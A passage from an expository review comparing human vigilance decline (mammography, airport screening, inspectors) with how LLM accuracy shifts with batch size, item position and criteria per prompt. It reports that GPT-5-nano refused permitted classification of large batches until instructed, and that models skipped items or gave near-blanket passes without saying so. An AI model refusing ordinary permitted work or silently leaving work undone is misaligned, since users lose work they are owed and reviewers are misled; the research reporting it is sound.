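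Klein and Feltmate doubt that any single explanation covers every case. Several of these processes can operate at once, and a decline in detection does not by itself show which ones caused it.

### Does discrimination really fall?

In 2016 Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued that much of the apparent loss of discrimination is a measurement error. Many vigilance tasks are so easy that people raise almost no false alarms. If people then apply a stricter criterion, hits can fall but false alarms have almost no room to fall. The standard formula then gives a lower d′ even if discrimination hasn't changed. *Beyond detection rate* (2025) makes the same criticism of current methods.

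Suppose a person's true d′ stays at 3.5 while their criterion shifts, lowering the hit rate from 84% to 69% and the true false alarm rate from 0.6% to 0.1%. With only 100 sound items in each period, the person will probably raise no false alarms in either, and the usual correction for zero counts will give a false alarm rate of about 0.5% both times. The calculated d′ then falls from about 3.6 to 3.1, so half of the shift in criterion is mistaken for a loss of discrimination.

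Thomson and colleagues ran an experiment to get around this problem. Participants looked for words naming four-legged creatures. For one group, some of the other words named creatures without four legs. These words are easy to mistake for targets, so they produce more false alarms. d′ fell over time when the researchers calculated it from all the words, but not when they used only the targets and these similar words. The criterion still shifted in the second analysis.

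*A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings discussed in Thomson et al* (Fraulini, 2017) disputes the theory and methods behind this argument. Klein and Feltmate also object that the argument ignores large parts of the literature. For example, Parasuraman's listeners rated their confidence after every sound, which gave much more information than counts of rare false alarms. A floor on false alarms may explain many results, but not all.

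Lapses are a second problem. A person who daydreams through some items and passes them will, like the citation agent that skipped items, have a lower d′ even if they judge the rest as well as before. A single hit rate and false alarm rate are not enough to distinguish such lapses from weaker judgment on every item.

Researchers can separate the effects of a stricter criterion, weaker discrimination and lapses of attention by varying the strength of the signal and plotting how often people report it at each strength. The result is usually an S-shaped curve. A stricter criterion moves the curve sideways, because people need a stronger signal before they report one. Weaker discrimination makes the curve less steep. Lapses lower the top of the curve, because inattentive people miss even obvious signals, and guesses raise the bottom.

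In *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, McCarley and Yamani (2021) compared psychometric curves from the first and last parts of a visual task with 99 young adults. In the last part, participants had a stricter criterion, more lapses and some loss of discrimination. *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms*, a commentary on their paper, applied the method to data from 553 people on a different task and found evidence of changes in criterion and lapse rate.

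*Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* tested 356 people under conditions meant to encourage a loss of discrimination, the ability to tell targets from non-targets. They judged the distance between two small marks in flickering visual noise, 40 times a minute. Over time, people became less willing to report a target and had more lapses, but the data gave decisive evidence against a loss of discrimination. The researchers also reanalysed an earlier study that had seemed to show such a loss, and traced the result to a badly specified model.

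Jason McCarley's *A Computational Cognitive Model of the Vigilance Decrement* (2025) criticises depletion theory as vague and qualitative at best. A computational model is more precise because it specifies how each mechanism produces responses. McCarley and colleagues had already used this approach in two related studies. Their models assume that on each trial a person either pays attention and compares the evidence with a threshold, or lapses and guesses. The researchers then estimate how discrimination, the threshold, the lapse rate and the guesses change over time. *Modeling the Vigilance Decrement in a Two-Boundary Signal Detection Task* applied such a model to a visual task in which hits clearly declined, and attributed the decline to a stricter threshold, more lapses and a change in guessing.

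The other study used a task closer to checking records. In *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, Gyles, Yamani and McCarley asked people to imagine monitoring a computer network. Every 1.5 seconds, participants saw four three-digit numbers and judged whether they came from normal activity, which averaged 490, or malicious activity, which averaged 510. One set in five was malicious. The 180 participants in the analysis showed no clear decline in performance over 12 minutes. Their hit rate and false alarm rate each fell by about one percentage point.

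In the model, the lapse rate still rose from 5% to 7%, and the chance of guessing "malicious" during a lapse fell from 70% to 56%. These figures imply that by the end, participants lapsed and guessed "normal" on about 3% of trials, up from 1.5%. But participants also became more precise at estimating the average of the four numbers, which partly offset the lapses. The hit rate can therefore stay stable even as people become less attentive and improve with practice.

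Recent studies that use the standard formulas still disagree about whether sensitivity (d′) falls over time. In *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement* (Skinner, Cook and colleagues, 2026), participants judged every image in a stream as short or long, so a failure to respond was distinct from a "short" verdict. The criterion rose over time, d′ did not change significantly, and failures to respond did not cause the rise. In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, the d′ of people without feedback fell over 18 minutes by about 1.1 standard deviations of the individual changes. In that study, d′ was calculated from hit and false alarm rates alone, so failures to respond could account for part of the fall.

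The evidence for a stricter criterion and more lapses is stronger than the evidence for a loss of discrimination. But most of the newer studies are short, some only 12 minutes long, so they cannot rule out a loss of discrimination that develops over a longer session.

### Mammograms in order

Breast screening provides the largest test of these ideas in real work. In England, two experts examine each woman's mammograms, usually in the same order. If both become less accurate as a session goes on, they will both be least accurate on the same women's mammograms. *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2014) sets out a trial in which the second expert would read the session's mammograms in reverse order.

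The trial ran for a year at 46 screening centres and included more than a million women. The researchers reported in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2016 that reversing one expert's reading order had no effect. This is weaker evidence against a decline than it seems. Suppose each expert's miss rate rises steadily from 20% at the start of a session to 30% at the end, and that a cancer goes undetected only if both experts miss it. If their errors are otherwise independent, they will miss 6.3% of cancers when they read in the same order and 6.2% when one reads in reverse. About 10,800 women in the trial had cancer, so the expected difference between the two halves of the trial would be about nine cancers, too few for even a trial of this size to detect reliably.

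A later analysis of the same data tested this more directly by comparing accuracy by position. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) counted how many women's mammograms each of 360 experts had examined since their last break of at least 20 minutes. They used only the first expert's decisions and compared positions up to the 200th, which most experts would need more than two hours to reach.

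| Position since the last break | Women recalled for further tests | Mean time per woman |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.66% | 73.7 seconds |
| 100th | 3.69% | 60.6 seconds |
| 200th | 3.24% | 55.1 seconds |

The experts recalled fewer women and worked faster as the session went on, but the share of cancers they detected did not change significantly. Overall accuracy rose because they raised fewer false alarms. Their criterion for recall became stricter, with no corresponding change in d′, a measure of how well they could tell cancer from non-cancer. The researchers suggest that experts start out recalling many women with minimal signs of cancer, so they miss few additional cancers when they first become stricter.

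The result does not rule out a small decline in detection. The odds of detecting a cancer changed by a factor of 0.998 for every five additional mammograms (95% confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 100 mammograms, this compounds to a fall of about 4% in the odds (range: an 11% fall to a 2% rise).

This estimate is very close to that of a Norwegian study that did report a decline in detection. The study covered 610,104 women and 148 radiologists. Over the first 100 cases, the number of cancers detected per thousand women fell by 5% and false alarms fell by 19%. The data left out cancers that the radiologists missed, so they could not be used to calculate a hit rate.

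Neither study assigned women to positions in the batch at random, so the mix of cases could have changed along the way, for example if radiologists put difficult cases aside for later. However, half of the sessions in the English trial were read in both directions, and recalls fell along the session in each direction, so differences between the women at the start and the end cannot explain the pattern. Recalls also fell when the researchers compared sessions of similar minimum length, so the pattern is unlikely to come from mixing fast experts who work long sessions with slower readers who work short ones.

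The experts could still choose when to stop. Someone who felt tired after 60 mammograms could take a break, and would then contribute no data for the 150th position. The study therefore describes people who chose to continue, and does not show what would happen if an employer made everyone read 200 in a row.

Breaks also reset the criterion, so they may not simply restore accuracy. Experts recalled about 5% of women at the start of a day's work and 4.7% after a break of 20 minutes or more. *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, 2012), an earlier study of seven readers, also found more recalls in the first ten cases after a break than in the next ten. Some of the experts' extra recalls after a break are false alarms.

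### Airport screeners and food-safety inspectors

Airports commonly limit X-ray screeners to about 20 minutes at a time. Buser and colleagues tested this limit at an international airport, in a field study that the 2024 mammography paper summarises. One group of screeners worked for the usual 20 minutes, while the other could work for up to 60 minutes and stop earlier if they chose. The airport's system inserted images of simulated weapons and explosives among the real bags, so the researchers knew what the screeners should have found. The two groups detected the same share of these threats, within the precision of the study.

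That precision was limited because only 22 screeners took part. The researchers also found little sign of a decline when bags arrived at a low or medium rate, but a decline appeared at a high rate. This fits the laboratory finding that a faster pace makes the decline worse. It also fits the search model, in which screeners miss more threats when they have less time per bag, although a constant shortage of time would lower detection from the start.

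Ibanez and Toffel (2020), in *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, analysed thousands of food-safety inspections and found that inspectors cited fewer violations after they had spent more of the day inspecting. They also cited fewer when a visit was likely to run past the time they usually finished work, which looks more like hurry than fatigue. Inspectors cited more violations when their previous visit was to an establishment with poor compliance.

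Nobody knows how many violations each establishment had, so these data cannot separate violations an inspector missed from those the inspector noticed and let pass. An inspector who finds a minor problem late in the day may decide it isn't worth the paperwork, which would be a stricter criterion for reporting. A shorter visit could also mean a less thorough search. The mammography and airport studies can measure detection more directly because later diagnoses or planted threats reveal many of the misses.

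### Why the laboratory decline is often larger

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found only four studies of the vigilance decrement in real work among 608 vigilance papers in a medical database. Two were the Norwegian and airport studies, and the other two were on radar. One of the radar studies, a brief wartime report, found a drop after 30 minutes for operators searching for submarines and after 45 minutes for those searching for aircraft. The other inserted simulated data into live air traffic and found no decline among 16 operators. With so few field studies, the contrast between laboratory and field depends heavily on mammography.

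The most important difference is probably how long the signal lasts. Mackworth's participants could permanently miss a skip if they looked away for two seconds. A mammogram stays on the screen until the expert makes a decision, so a short lapse delays the decision but doesn't necessarily cause the expert to miss a cancer. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline when signals stay in view. By this reasoning, a person who checks a long list of citations at their own pace should resemble the mammography expert more than the radar operator.

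People who control the pace can also slow down for a difficult item or take a break when their attention drifts. In the laboratory, the next item usually arrives on a fixed schedule. The screeners who could choose when to stop also reported being more engaged, which may have helped.

Laboratory participants also have more to learn than professionals about how common signals are. In the network-monitoring experiment, half of the practice trials contained a signal, but only a fifth of the later ones did. A professional who has read thousands of mammograms already knows that cancer is rare. Still, experience does not remove the shift entirely, since the experts' recall rate rose again after each break.

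Motivation may matter too, because a missed signal in an experiment harms nobody. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) looked for changes in detection performance during reading sessions in six radiology experiments, whose image sets contained far more disease than ordinary screening does. The later mammography paper lists this review among the experiments that show a vigilance decrement. Since the review and the English trial both involved medical images, the the high prevalence of disease and the lack of real consequences could each help explain their different results.

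Researchers also tend to choose laboratory tasks that produce a decline, because they need one to study its causes. Shalev notes that newer tasks are demanding enough to lower performance within minutes. Results from these tasks show what can happen when signals are brief and the pace is forced, but they are a poor guide to how much accuracy inspectors will lose when items stay in view and inspectors set their own pace.

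## How accuracy changes with the number of items in one prompt

Putting many items in one prompt saves money because the model reads the instructions once instead of once per item. Researchers first tested the practice to measure how much it reduces accuracy. In *Batch Prompting*, Cheng, Kasai and Yu (2023) gave Codex, an early OpenAI model, up to six questions per prompt on ten standard datasets. Changes in accuracy ranged from −4.0 to +3.0 percentage points, with an average loss of about one point. These figures make batching look better than it otherwise would, because they use the batch size that worked best on each dataset. On the five datasets where the researchers compared sizes, accuracy usually fell as batches grew, with a clear drop at six questions on four of them.

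Wang, Kodner and Rambow (2024) tested prompts with up to 100 items in *Exploring the Zero-Shot Capabilities of LLMs Handling Multiple Problems at once*. Seven models of the time, including GPT-4, sorted short texts into categories on six benchmarks. The models got 75.5% right when given the texts one at a time and 72.3% right when given them in batches.

The wording of the request mattered much more than batching did. Accuracy was 12 points lower when Wang and colleagues asked for a list of the items in each category instead of a label for every item, and 32 points lower when they asked about each category in a separate prompt. These gaps appeared even with three to five items. An editor who asks "which of these citations are defective?" is requesting such a list, and may get more accurate answers by asking for a verdict on each citation.

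### Short texts in batches of up to 1,000

Newer models handle far larger batches. In *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026) had eight models classify 3,962 tweets about content moderation, using nine batch sizes from 1 to 1,000. Two trained assistants had already labelled the tweets. The models answered four questions, such as whether a tweet was relevant and which topic it covered, with a separate prompt for each question.

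Six of the eight models lost less than two points of accuracy between batches of 1 and batches of 100. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost no more than 1.1 points at any size. The Google and Alibaba models had lost three or four points by batches of 1,000. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, lost 27 to 36 points in batches of 250 or more. The researchers' software couldn't read many of these two models' replies, so wrong verdicts may account for only part of that loss.

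These averages cover all four questions. The relevance question is closest to a check because its answer is yes or no, and accuracy on it fell more than the average. Most models lost five to nine points on it by 1,000 tweets. On the topic question, several models improved in larger batches, perhaps because seeing many tweets together helped them tell the topics apart. The results for the largest batches are less certain. Each condition ran only once, and only 611 tweets had a topic label, so the topic score at 1,000 comes from a single reply.

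In *Low-Latency Semantic Processing with Optimal Prompt-Level Batching*, Qu, Madden and Li (2026) found no decline in accuracy with up to 100 items in one prompt on three tasks with short texts. In one task, Gemini 3 Flash judged whether film reviews were clearly positive and was right about 90% of the time at every batch size. But each task had only 100 items, so the standard error at 90% accuracy is three percentage points. The study could easily have missed losses as small as the ones Pipal and colleagues measured.

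On a fourth task, finding research papers on a given subject, scores for two of the five models rose and fell as batch size changed. These scores provide almost no evidence about the effect of batching, because only one of the 100 papers was relevant. Qu and colleagues scored the task with F1, which combines the hit rate with the share of flagged items that are correct. A model that flags only the relevant paper scores 1. Adding a single false alarm lowers the score to 0.67, and missing the relevant paper lowers it to 0.

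Very large batches save little additional time over smaller ones. Qu and colleagues calculate that prompts with eight texts achieve a median of 89% of the time savings possible from batching.

### Screening abstracts

Screening abstracts for a medical review is closer to the citation example, because most abstracts are irrelevant and missing a relevant one matters. Fagerberg, Sallander and colleagues (2026), in *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance*, had four models screen 790 references for a review of stem-cell treatment after heart attacks. Of the 790, 93 (11.8%) were relevant. The researchers used nine batch sizes, from 1 to 790, and ran each ten times with the references in the same random order. Here a hit is a relevant reference that the model includes.

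| Model | Hit rate at 100 | False alarm rate at 100 | Largest batch completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 2% | 200 |
| GPT-5 mini | 99% | 4% | 400 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 5% | 790 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95% | 7% | 400 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro still caught 98% of the relevant references when all 790 references were in one prompt. GPT-5 mini caught 99% with 100 references in the prompt (about 1 missed), 88% with 200 (about 11 missed) and 48% with 400 (about 48 missed).

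A stricter criterion cannot explain the drop in hits, because it would have lowered false alarms too, and they rose from 4% to 8%. The standard formula gives a drop in d′ from about 4.1 to 1.4. The confidence interval for the false alarm rate at 400 runs from 0% to 19%, but even a rate of 1% would put d′ at only 2.3. Overall accuracy fell less, from about 96% to 87%, because most references were irrelevant and the model still excluded most of those.

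Two models did worst with one reference per prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash found 85% of the relevant references one at a time and 98% in batches of 200. GPT-5 found 95% one at a time and 97% to 99% in batches. This may be because the 93 relevant references came from only 53 clinical trials. A model that sees several publications from the same trial together may more easily recognise a brief protocol or follow-up report. The citations in a bibliography usually aren't connected in this way, so an editor may not get the same benefit from batching.

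### What the collapse at 1,000 items measures

Chen and colleagues found the sharpest decline when they tested sixteen models on batches of 2 to 2,000 items. The eight tasks were easy ones, such as telling odd numbers from even ones or identifying the language of a paragraph. The model had to process every item and report a total, such as the number of odd numbers. On every task except arithmetic, the average success rate stayed above 60% in batches of fewer than 50 items. Success dropped noticeably above 200 items, and at 1,000 no model gave the right total more than 40% of the time.

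A constant error rate per item could produce much the same collapse in the accuracy of totals, as it could with whole-batch success. Accuracy on totals falls less steeply than whole-batch success because errors can cancel out. For example, calling one odd number even and one even number odd leaves the count unchanged. The table shows how often a model with constant 99.5% accuracy per item would report the right count if errors in each direction were equally common and it always added correctly.

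| Items in the batch | Chance of no wrong verdicts | Chance of the right count |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 91% |
| 100 | 61% | 65% |
| 200 | 37% | 47% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 18% |
| 2,000 | 0.004% | 13% |

This model's accuracy per item never falls, but its success rate drops from 91% to 13%. All sixteen real models had success rates below 20% at 2,000 items.

The same problem affects the paper's main conclusion, that the number of items matters more than the length of the text. A constant error rate per item would produce all the evidence for this conclusion, because each extra item adds another chance to make a mistake and extra length does not. Across all the batches, success had a correlation of −0.61 with the number of items and −0.37 with length. Among batches with the same number of items, length made no measurable difference. Padding the items with irrelevant sentences raised their average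 length from 136 to 326 tokens but hardly changed the success rate. This suggests that irrelevant text did little harm, although the padding was a few repeated sentences about grass and sky, which are easy to ignore.

Verdicts on individual items give a better test than totals. In a second version of the experiment, twelve of the models had to write a verdict for each item before the total. Chen and colleagues report how many batches contained at least one wrong verdict, and the average number of wrong verdicts in those batches. Each model received 385 batches with about 138,000 items in all. The table gives estimates, based on these figures, of the share of verdicts that were right for seven of the models. The success rates in the second column come from the first version, in which the model reported only a total.

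| Model | Right totals | Batches with a wrong verdict | Wrong verdicts per such batch | Estimated accuracy per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.7% | 13.4% | 5.5 | 99.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 66.5% | 11.2% | 10.3 | 99.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 60.8% | 15.8% | 11.8 | 99.5% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 69.4% | 16.0% | 15.4 | 99.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 67.5% | 21.0% | 49.5 | 97.1% |
| Llama 3.3 | 39.0% | 35.6% | 53.8 | 94.7% |
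| Grok 4 Fast | 67.0% | 22.4% | 117.3 | 92.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the right total less often than any of the other fifteen models, but about 99.8% of its individual verdicts were right. Grok 4 Fast got the total right much more often, though its verdicts were much less accurate. Some models evidently judge items well but count them badly, which would not matter to an editor who only needs the verdicts. The estimates of verdict accuracy are probably a little high, because unreadable replies contained no verdicts to score and came mostly from the largest batches.

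The drop in accuracy should be measured from how well the models do on single items. The researchers kept only items that nine of the sixteen models had all answered correctly one at a time, and they expected the other seven to do about as well. Accuracy on a second single-item test would still have been slightly below 100%, because a model that gets an item right nine times out of ten will usually pass one test on it but sometimes fail the next. Averaged over all the items, batching lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by a fraction of a percentage point at most, and more than three quarters of those items were in batches of 1,000 or 2,000.

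The decline in accuracy looks real for the weaker models. If Grok 4 Fast had made mistakes at a constant rate of 7%, about 77% of its batches would have contained at least one mistake. Only 22% did, so its mistakes were bunched, with more than 100 in a typical batch with any mistakes. Some of the bunching occurred because some tasks are harder than others. But every item had passed the single-item test, which Grok 4 Fast took, so difficulty alone is unlikely to explain so many mistakes in one batch.

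### Many criteria for one long record

A batch can also consist of many questions about the same thing. Someone reviewing an agent's work might ask whether the agent ran the tests, read each file before editing it and followed the project's rules. Each question gets its own answer, so each counts as an item, but the evidence for all of them is in one long trajectory.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents RuVerBench, a benchmark that tests this kind of checking. Each of its 2,458 cases pairs an AI's output with one criterion. In 1,615 cases the output is a research report, averaging 7,100 tokens. In the other 843 it is a coding agent's trajectory, averaging 49,400 tokens and running up to 180 turns. Two groups of people independently judged whether each output met its criterion. They agreed on 90.4% of the cases and settled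 the rest by going back to the evidence.

Peng and colleagues score models by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of met criteria that the model passes and the share of unmet criteria that it fails. Guessing scores 50. With one criterion per call, the best models scored 94.7 on the reports and 89.4 on the trajectories, about the same as the human annotators.

The researchers then put several criteria in each call, using six models and a fifth of the benchmark. The table shows the change in score for four of the models.

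| Model | Reports, 2 criteria | Reports, 3 | Reports, 4 | Coding, 2 criteria | Coding, 3 | Coding, 4 | Coding, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | −1.7 | −2.6 | −1.1 | −20.0 | −25.6 | −31.3 | −19.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −2.6 | −6.5 | −1.9 | −8.9 | −27.8 | −26.0 | −31.6 |
| GLM-5.1 | +0.3 | −5.4 | −1.1 | −4.9 | −19.3 | −23.0 | −35.4 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | −0.2 | −4.9 | −0.8 | −1.9 | −11.5 | −15.7 | −25.8 |

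Batching reduced accuracy only slightly on the reports, but on the coding trajectories all six models lost accuracy once a call contained four or five criteria, often by 10 to 35 points. Most models in the tweet study lost less with 100 items than these models lost with three.

The exact sizes of these losses are unreliable. A fifth of the coding cases is about 169 criteria, and only about 29 of those would be unmet. The score averages four categories of criteria, and the smallest may contain only three unmet ones, in which case one extra mistake there would lower the overall score by about four points. The researchers also sorted the results by the number of criteria each call actually contained, so different columns may cover different trajectories. This may be why one model gained 6.6 points with three criteria per call. Still, all six models got worse with four or five criteria per call,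 and the drops were much larger than the variation between repeated runs of the same check.

Peng and colleagues assigned random verdicts to unreadable replies, but such replies probably did not cause the losses. Even if half the replies had been unreadable, a model's score would have fallen only from 80 to 65.

The models may instead have begun to pass almost everything. Kimi K2.6 had a balanced accuracy of 84.3 on the full set of coding cases with one criterion per call, so a loss of 31 points would leave it barely above the 50 that a model gets by passing every criterion. The plain accuracy of a model that passed everything would still be 83%, because the agents had met 83% of the coding criteria. The reviewer would see a long list of passes and no sign of trouble. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) reports that judging criteria together lowered accuracy in seven of eight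 settings, and that a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, answered yes more often both to criteria that were met and to criteria that were not. The effects on a larger model were smaller.

Adding criteria lowers accuracy much less when the evidence is short. Pipal and colleagues asked up to 25 questions about each tweet, with 25 tweets in the prompt. For seven of the eight models, accuracy was 1.6 to 6.1 points lower with 25 questions than with one question at a time. With up to ten questions, those seven lost no more than 2.2 points. The researchers also tested a prompt of the same length with four questions and background text in place of the other 21. Accuracy was the same as with four questions and no extra text, so the losses came from the additional questions, not the length.

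When a model answers several questions about a tweet, the evidence for all of them is in the same few dozen words. To check whether a coding agent read each file before editing it, a model has to find every edit in a trajectory of 49,400 tokens, then look for an earlier read of the same file. Five such criteria require five separate searches. Human inspectors often miss defects because their search is incomplete, and a model that has to write five verdicts after one reading may miss them for the same reason. Checking each criterion in a separate call could help, but the five calls would process about 250,000 tokens instead of about 50,000.

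### Missing verdicts and unreadable replies

With large batches, the model may also stop early, skip items or produce a reply that software cannot read. These failures should be counted separately from errors of judgment, because a wrong verdict looks like a right one, while a program can detect an unreadable reply and send the request again.

Some failures are specific to one model and one task. *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs* (Hilbig, 2026) used 34 political science tasks to test five models that can run on a laptop. Putting ten items in each prompt barely changed average F1 scores among the usable replies (by between −0.023 and +0.010), but one model gave unusable output for 72% of the items on one task, and another did so for 51% on a different task. In a separate test, GPT-5.5, a much larger model, gave unusable output for 68% of the items in that second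 task. With one item per prompt, 0.064% of outputs were unusable.

Very large batches can also lead models to return unusable replies or leave the task undone. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, unreadable replies became much more common above 200 items and reached nearly 30% at 2,000. Fagerberg and colleagues could not get GPT-5 to complete a batch of 400 abstracts, even after several attempts. GPT-5-nano sometimes refused to classify large batches of tweets, treating the request as outside its intended use, and Pipal and colleagues had to add an instruction telling it to comply. *Towards Cost-effective LLMs Routing with Batch Prompting* (2026) reports repetitive or malformed output from a small Qwen3 model in batches of more than 50.

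Skipped items are harder to notice than a reply that fails completely. Chen and colleagues found 171 batches, out of 4,620, in which the model gave verdicts for the first few items and left out the rest. Almost all of these had 500 items or more, and the problem affected nearly one in seven batches of that size. The model suggested splitting up the work in only 27 of the 171 cases, and 19 of those 27 came from GPT-5 Nano. If a program treats items without a verdict as sound, it misses every defect among them.

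A verdict can also end up next to the wrong item. Suppose a model skips the 150th abstract, numbers the rest consecutively and adds an extra row at the end. The table has the right number of rows, but every verdict after the 149th belongs to the next abstract. If the abstracts are in random order, the hit rate among the shifted rows falls to the share of abstracts the model includes overall, about 15% for GPT-5 mini. If such slips affected about 60% of GPT-5 mini's verdicts in the batches of 400, its hit rate would fall from 99% to about 48%, as Fagerberg and colleagues measured, but ordinary misjudgment could produce the same figure. To prevent slips, Peng and colleagues gave each criterion an identifier and required the model to repeat it beside the verdict.

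The studies also score these failures differently. Chen and colleagues retried unreadable replies up to three times and then counted them as wrong. Fagerberg and colleagues also retried, but left out the runs that still failed, and they acknowledge that this may make some models look better near their limits. Hilbig calculated the averages both ways and found almost no difference, because the failures were concentrated in a few of the 34 tasks.

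### Why the results differ

The choice of model explains much of the disagreement. Van Can, Aydemir and Dalpiaz, in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, gave three small models software requirements in batches of 1 to 64 and asked whether each requirement included a quality goal, such as speed or security. The table shows F1 scores averaged over four datasets.

| Model | 1 item | 8 items | 32 items | 64 items |
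|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 14B | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

As the number of items per prompt grew, Llama got worse, DeepSeek improved greatly, and Gemma did best with eight items. DeepSeek had the most room to improve because its score with one item was poor. On another task, deciding whether a requirement described a function of the software, batch size had little effect on Gemma or DeepSeek.

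GPT-5 mini broke down in two studies, somewhere between 100 and 250 tweets in one and between 100 and 400 abstracts in the other, although the studies used different reasoning settings. A model's context window does not reliably predict where it will break down. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini both accept 400,000 tokens of input, but in the abstract study GPT-5 returned nothing usable at 400 abstracts, while GPT-5 mini returned a complete table with half the relevant abstracts missing.

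*Navigating the Prompt Space* (2026) compared five batch sizes and found that one text per prompt was not the most accurate choice in more than half of its configurations. This doesn't show that batching improves accuracy, because single texts would fail to come first in about 80% of configurations even if batch size made no difference. The result mainly suggests that accuracy differed only slightly among the smaller sizes. At the largest size, 1,000 texts, accuracy clearly fell, especially for GPT-4o.

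Accuracy seems to fall more on harder judgments, though the evidence is mostly older. Cheng and colleagues saw their largest loss on the dataset where accuracy started lowest. Slator's *How to Balance Cost and Quality in AI Translation Evaluation* describes a 2025 experiment in which models scored translations in batches of up to 16, and their agreement with human judges generally fell as batches grew. Scoring a translation takes finer distinctions than deciding whether a film review is positive, which may be why problems appeared in much smaller batches.

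Batching reduced accuracy more when items were longer in the 2023 experiments, where Codex answered questions about tables. Accuracy fell most steeply with tables of 216 tokens and least with tables of 24. Qu and colleagues found no such drop in 2026 with legal contracts of about 9,800 tokens each, in batches of up to ten. Those prompts were about twice as long as the coding trajectories in RuVerBench, so length alone cannot explain the losses in RuVerBench. The model can find the answers for each contract without reading the others.

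Finally, average accuracy can stay the same while many individual verdicts change. Xie and Alanwar found that regrouping the same items into different batches changed 11% to 22% of decisions, but a standard measure of how well the model separated good items from bad ones changed by at most 0.033.

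## How an item's position and neighbours change its verdict

Average accuracy doesn't show whether accuracy declines along the batch. If a model behaved like a person in a vigilance experiment, it would check early items well and late items badly, and the early ones would keep the average up. Few experiments have scored verdicts by position, and their results are inconsistent.

### Do late items fare worse than early ones?

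Wang and colleagues looked for this pattern in their prompts of up to 100 texts. They tracked how errors accumulated from the first text to the last, and found no clear bias towards any position in the larger batches. The models date from 2023 and 2024. The main results are averages over several datasets, which could hide a small decline or opposite trends on different tasks.

In their March 2026 counting experiments, Chen and colleagues shuffled some batches twice, and models gave the right total about as often as before. This is weak evidence about accuracy on late items, because a model that always misjudged the last tenth of a list would misjudge the same number of items after each shuffle, even though the items themselves would differ.

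In their October experiment, Chen and colleagues asked models to name the more common of two labels among 2,000 items. This experiment was better suited to finding a position effect because the items were grouped by label. Each of the fifteen models' accuracy differed by at least 40 percentage points between the best and worst orders, and some differed by about 90. Models usually did best when the 1,100 majority items came first, and more than half did worst when those items were in the middle.

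The models may have skipped most of the list. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the researchers read 222 records of this reasoning that led to a wrong answer. In 72% of them, the model mainly went through items from the beginning and typically stopped within the first 200, although the prompt told it to evaluate every item. Across all valid runs, only 30 records mentioned all 2,000 items, and 29 of those ended in the right answer.

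Suppose a model reads only the first 200 items. If the order is random, about 110 of them have the majority label, and the model identifies that label correctly about nine times in ten. If the 900 minority items come first, the model reads only minority items and is always wrong.

This resembles the search failures of the FAA's inspectors, who sometimes moved straight past a cracked rivet. The models gave one answer for the whole list, so they could skip items without the answer showing it. Skipping is harder when an editor requires a verdict on every citation. But skipping may not fully explain the effect of order, because order still mattered in lists of 100, where the models mentioned nearly every item in their written reasoning.

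In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, a study of separate verdicts, the small model that answered yes more often when it judged criteria together did so at every position in the list. The increase was much larger for early and middle criteria than for those near the end, which is the opposite of a late decline. The researchers did not shuffle the criteria for this comparison, so the model's verdicts on the early ones may have been easier to sway.

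Position can also affect errors when models follow a long list of instructions rather than check a batch of work. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) tested models on writing a business report that had to include up to 500 keywords. According to the summary of its results in *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026), models missed early and late instructions about equally often when there were few. At 150 to 200 instructions, they missed noticeably more of the late ones. At the highest loads, errors were spread evenly again.

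Those loads are probably out of date. *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, a blog post by the software company Arize, reports a large improvement when the company repeated the test on 2026 models. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) found no consistent link between an instruction's position and compliance in lists of up to ten.

Kutomanov's own experiment showed the clearest decline. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, had to replace certain words in meaningless text according to a list of rules. Across 642,430 replacements, accuracy stayed level early in the answer and then fell. In the fitted model, each doubling of the position far into the answer cut the odds of a correct replacement by a factor of about 14. Accuracy at the start of the answer was also lower in texts of more than 320 words, so total length had a separate effect. However,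 the model had to keep its place in a long string of unrelated words, which is much harder than working through a numbered list.

Some models do worse on items late in a batch, while others do worse on items in the middle. The pattern depends on the task and the load, so there is no general decline towards the end of a batch.

### The same items in different batches

An item's position and neighbours can change its verdict even if late items are no worse off on average. Xie and Alanwar measured how far models depart from separability, which requires that neither makes any difference. They used three tasks with 2,000 items each:

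- **Harm:** the model rated social-media comments on a five-level scale. The decision was whether a comment contained at least a personal insult or harassment.
- **Grading:** the model marked students' short science answers as incorrect, partially correct or correct. The decision was whether the answer was correct.
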